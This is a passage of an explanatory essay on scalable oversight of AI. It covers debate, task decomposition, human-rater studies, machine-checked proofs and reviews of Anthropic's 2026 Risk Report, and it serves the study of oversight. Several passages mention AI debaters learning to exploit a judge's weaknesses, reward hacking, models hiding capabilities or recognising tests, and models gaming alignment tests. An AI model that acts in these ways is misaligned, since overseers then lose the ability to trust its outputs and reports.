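Some methods try to give the overseer less to judge. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model picks the winner. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose, because the opponent can point out the flaw to the judge.

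The idea works best on a problem like a calculation with 1,000 steps. One system publishes the result of every step. The other disputes the final figure and says whether the result halfway through is already wrong. If it is, the error is in the first half. If not, it is in the second. They keep halving the disputed part until, after ten rounds, only one step is left, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. By checking that step, the judge can settle a dispute over a calculation she could not have followed, without knowing where either system tends to fail.

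*Task decomposition* also replaces one large judgment with several small ones. A person who can't judge a 200-page report might be able to judge whether each table matches its data and whether each conclusion follows from the tables. If some of these questions are still too hard, she or an AI system can split them further. In *recursive reward modelling*, people train AI systems on the smaller tasks, then use those systems to help evaluate the larger one.

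The main objection is that the error may be hard to find among the steps. Suppose the argument for a false answer has 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and neither system knows which. The honest system may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but each time the argument is halved, it can only guess which half contains the flaw. Its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. If it guesses wrong even once, the judge checks a sound step and sides with the wrong system. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 proposal by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues to reduce the problem.

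Decomposition can hide an error when the parts leave out something the whole task requires. If someone splits the billing program from the earlier experiment into adding up charges, applying tax and printing the total, each part may pass its check even though the program ignores refunds.

Computer scientists have long studied how a weak verifier can check the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that the classical results don't carry over directly when the computation includes a step, such as human judgment, whose inner workings nobody can inspect. It also notes that some existing approaches in effect put one of the powerful systems on the verifier's side, although oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any of those systems.

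The human verifier can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 40% of the time and five independent rounds at most about 1% of the time. But if the person misunderstands the subject in the same way each time, the rounds aren't independent, and adding more may help very little.

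### Debates in front of human judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people who knew little about the topics being debated. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after they read the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. The five experiments with human judges used 507 people in all.

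Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. In *consultancy*, where the judge questions a single AI adviser who argues for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is some of the best recent evidence that debate helps people, but people who set aside their beliefs and guessed between the two options would also have improved, from 41.3% to 50%. With an average of about 100 people per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit extended to related questions the debate had not covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

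Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% after the debate. AI judges improved much less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance. This inconsistency matters because developers would need AI judges to supervise training on a large scale.

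Carro and colleagues' survey of earlier work found similarly mixed results. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that training models through debate reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found the same year that debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If a human judge has a failure region of her own, a persuasive system has an incentive to steer the argument into it, as the adversary steered its games against KataGo.

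*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify. It favours this approach over debate when the judge is much weaker than the models. This makes the judge's task easier, but she still has to rely on the models to choose the right points.

### What people correct with and without help

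A person who checks an AI system helps only when she corrects it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions with known answers. The questions included whether an agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was deceiving someone and whether a factual claim was true. On each question, three people answered without help and others answered with one of two kinds of assistance. The researchers took each group's most common answer as its verdict.

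Working alone, the groups were right on 62.5% of questions and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped more with each other than with the groups' errors, so a human opinion was more useful than a second model's.

In one form of assistance, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, a form of task decomposition, Gemini split the question into parts, suggested answers to the parts where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater. The table shows approximate numbers of questions, calculated from the reported percentages.

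| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **Several answers from Sonnet** | | |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's errors that people got right | 500 (36.7%) | 280 (20.6%) |
| Sonnet's right answers that people got wrong | 610 | 420 |
| **Parts of the question from Gemini** | | |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's errors that people got right | 520 (36.2%) | 320 (21.8%) |
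| Gemini's right answers that people got wrong | 560 | 270 |

With Gemini's help, people scored two points higher overall but corrected about 200 fewer of its errors. Their scores rose because they agreed with it more often when it was right. An organisation that judged its oversight by the reviewers' accuracy would have counted this as progress, even though the reviewers had become worse at catching Gemini's mistakes.

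The assistance often gave people little to do or failed to direct them to the right answer. On one set of factual questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work. On one test of deception, when Sonnet's leading answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. People also recognised fewer unsafe plans with help (81.2% and 84.9%) than without it (89.7%).

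The study did not isolate the effect of the assistance, so these comparisons don't prove that it caused the losses. The benchmark answers also came from separate runs in which the models could search the web for some questions, while the assistants could not. Still, the pattern was similar with both methods and resembles what happened when physicians saw advice from a failing heart-sound system.

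Shi and colleagues also tried to choose between the human and AI answers automatically, using signals such as stated confidence. Across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and method, the best policy for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points lower than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Although they could measure how much people might contribute, they could not reliably tell when to believe them.

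Rare errors would make that choice harder. The researchers chose questions because models often fail on them. If unassisted people were as accurate in the thousand-case example as in the study, they would be right on about four of the ten cases the system gets wrong, and wrong on about 235 of the 990 it gets right. Checking every disagreement in full would cost at least 235 units, while letting all ten errors through would cost 200.

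One promising alternative is to show people search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately with this approach.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some outputs can be checked by a program, so a reviewer needs neither a map of the system's failures nor a persuasive opponent. In a *machine-checked proof*, a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from stated rules. A proof that passes is equally good whether or not the system that wrote it is reliable. If the system failed on 99 of 100 attempts, the checker would reject those failures, and the user would lose only computing time.

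Until recently, such proofs were too laborious for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

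A proof establishes only the claim someone wrote down, which programmers call the *specification*. For one library for RISC-V computer chips, the proofs show that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as the program runs one task at a time. They don't cover longer inputs or programs that run several tasks at once, and a program that never crashes can still compute the wrong result. Likewise, a computer could correctly prove that the faulty billing program always returns the sum of a member's charges, but members would still not get their refunds.

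With formal proof, people have to judge the specification instead of the program. This is often easier, because a specification can be much shorter than the code and its proof. But if the specification contains an error that nobody notices, none of the later checks will catch it.

Software can write some specifications too. *lf-lean*, a report from Theorem, describes a tool that takes code written for the proof system Rocq and generates a theorem that any faithful translation into Lean, another proof system, must satisfy. This works because the original code defines what the translation should do. If the original contains a mistake, a faithful translation will preserve it, so somebody still has to judge the original. And no one has a formal specification for sound legal advice, or for staying within the spirit of a security exercise.

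### Judging a risk with weak evidence

Developers already have to decide how far to trust systems that nobody can fully check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. This claim rests partly on extrapolation from experience with earlier Anthropic models. The report lists as limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

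Anthropic rated the risk as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, the previous rating was "very low", and Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

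Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

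A reviewer can agree with an assessment that the risk is probably low and still doubt that the assessment is informative. Suppose she initially puts the chance of high risk at 10%, and the assessment reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. After reading a report of "low", she should still put the chance of high risk at nearly 8%, so she has learned very little from the assessment.

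Limited capability is a sensible reason for reassurance because it doesn't depend on knowing what a model will try to do. But it will stop applying as models improve, and testers can measure capability only if models don't conceal it. Testers will then need better ways to measure intentions, and Cotra sees no settled method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests the companies report.

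In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. This time the reviewers had extensive access to non-public data. They again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
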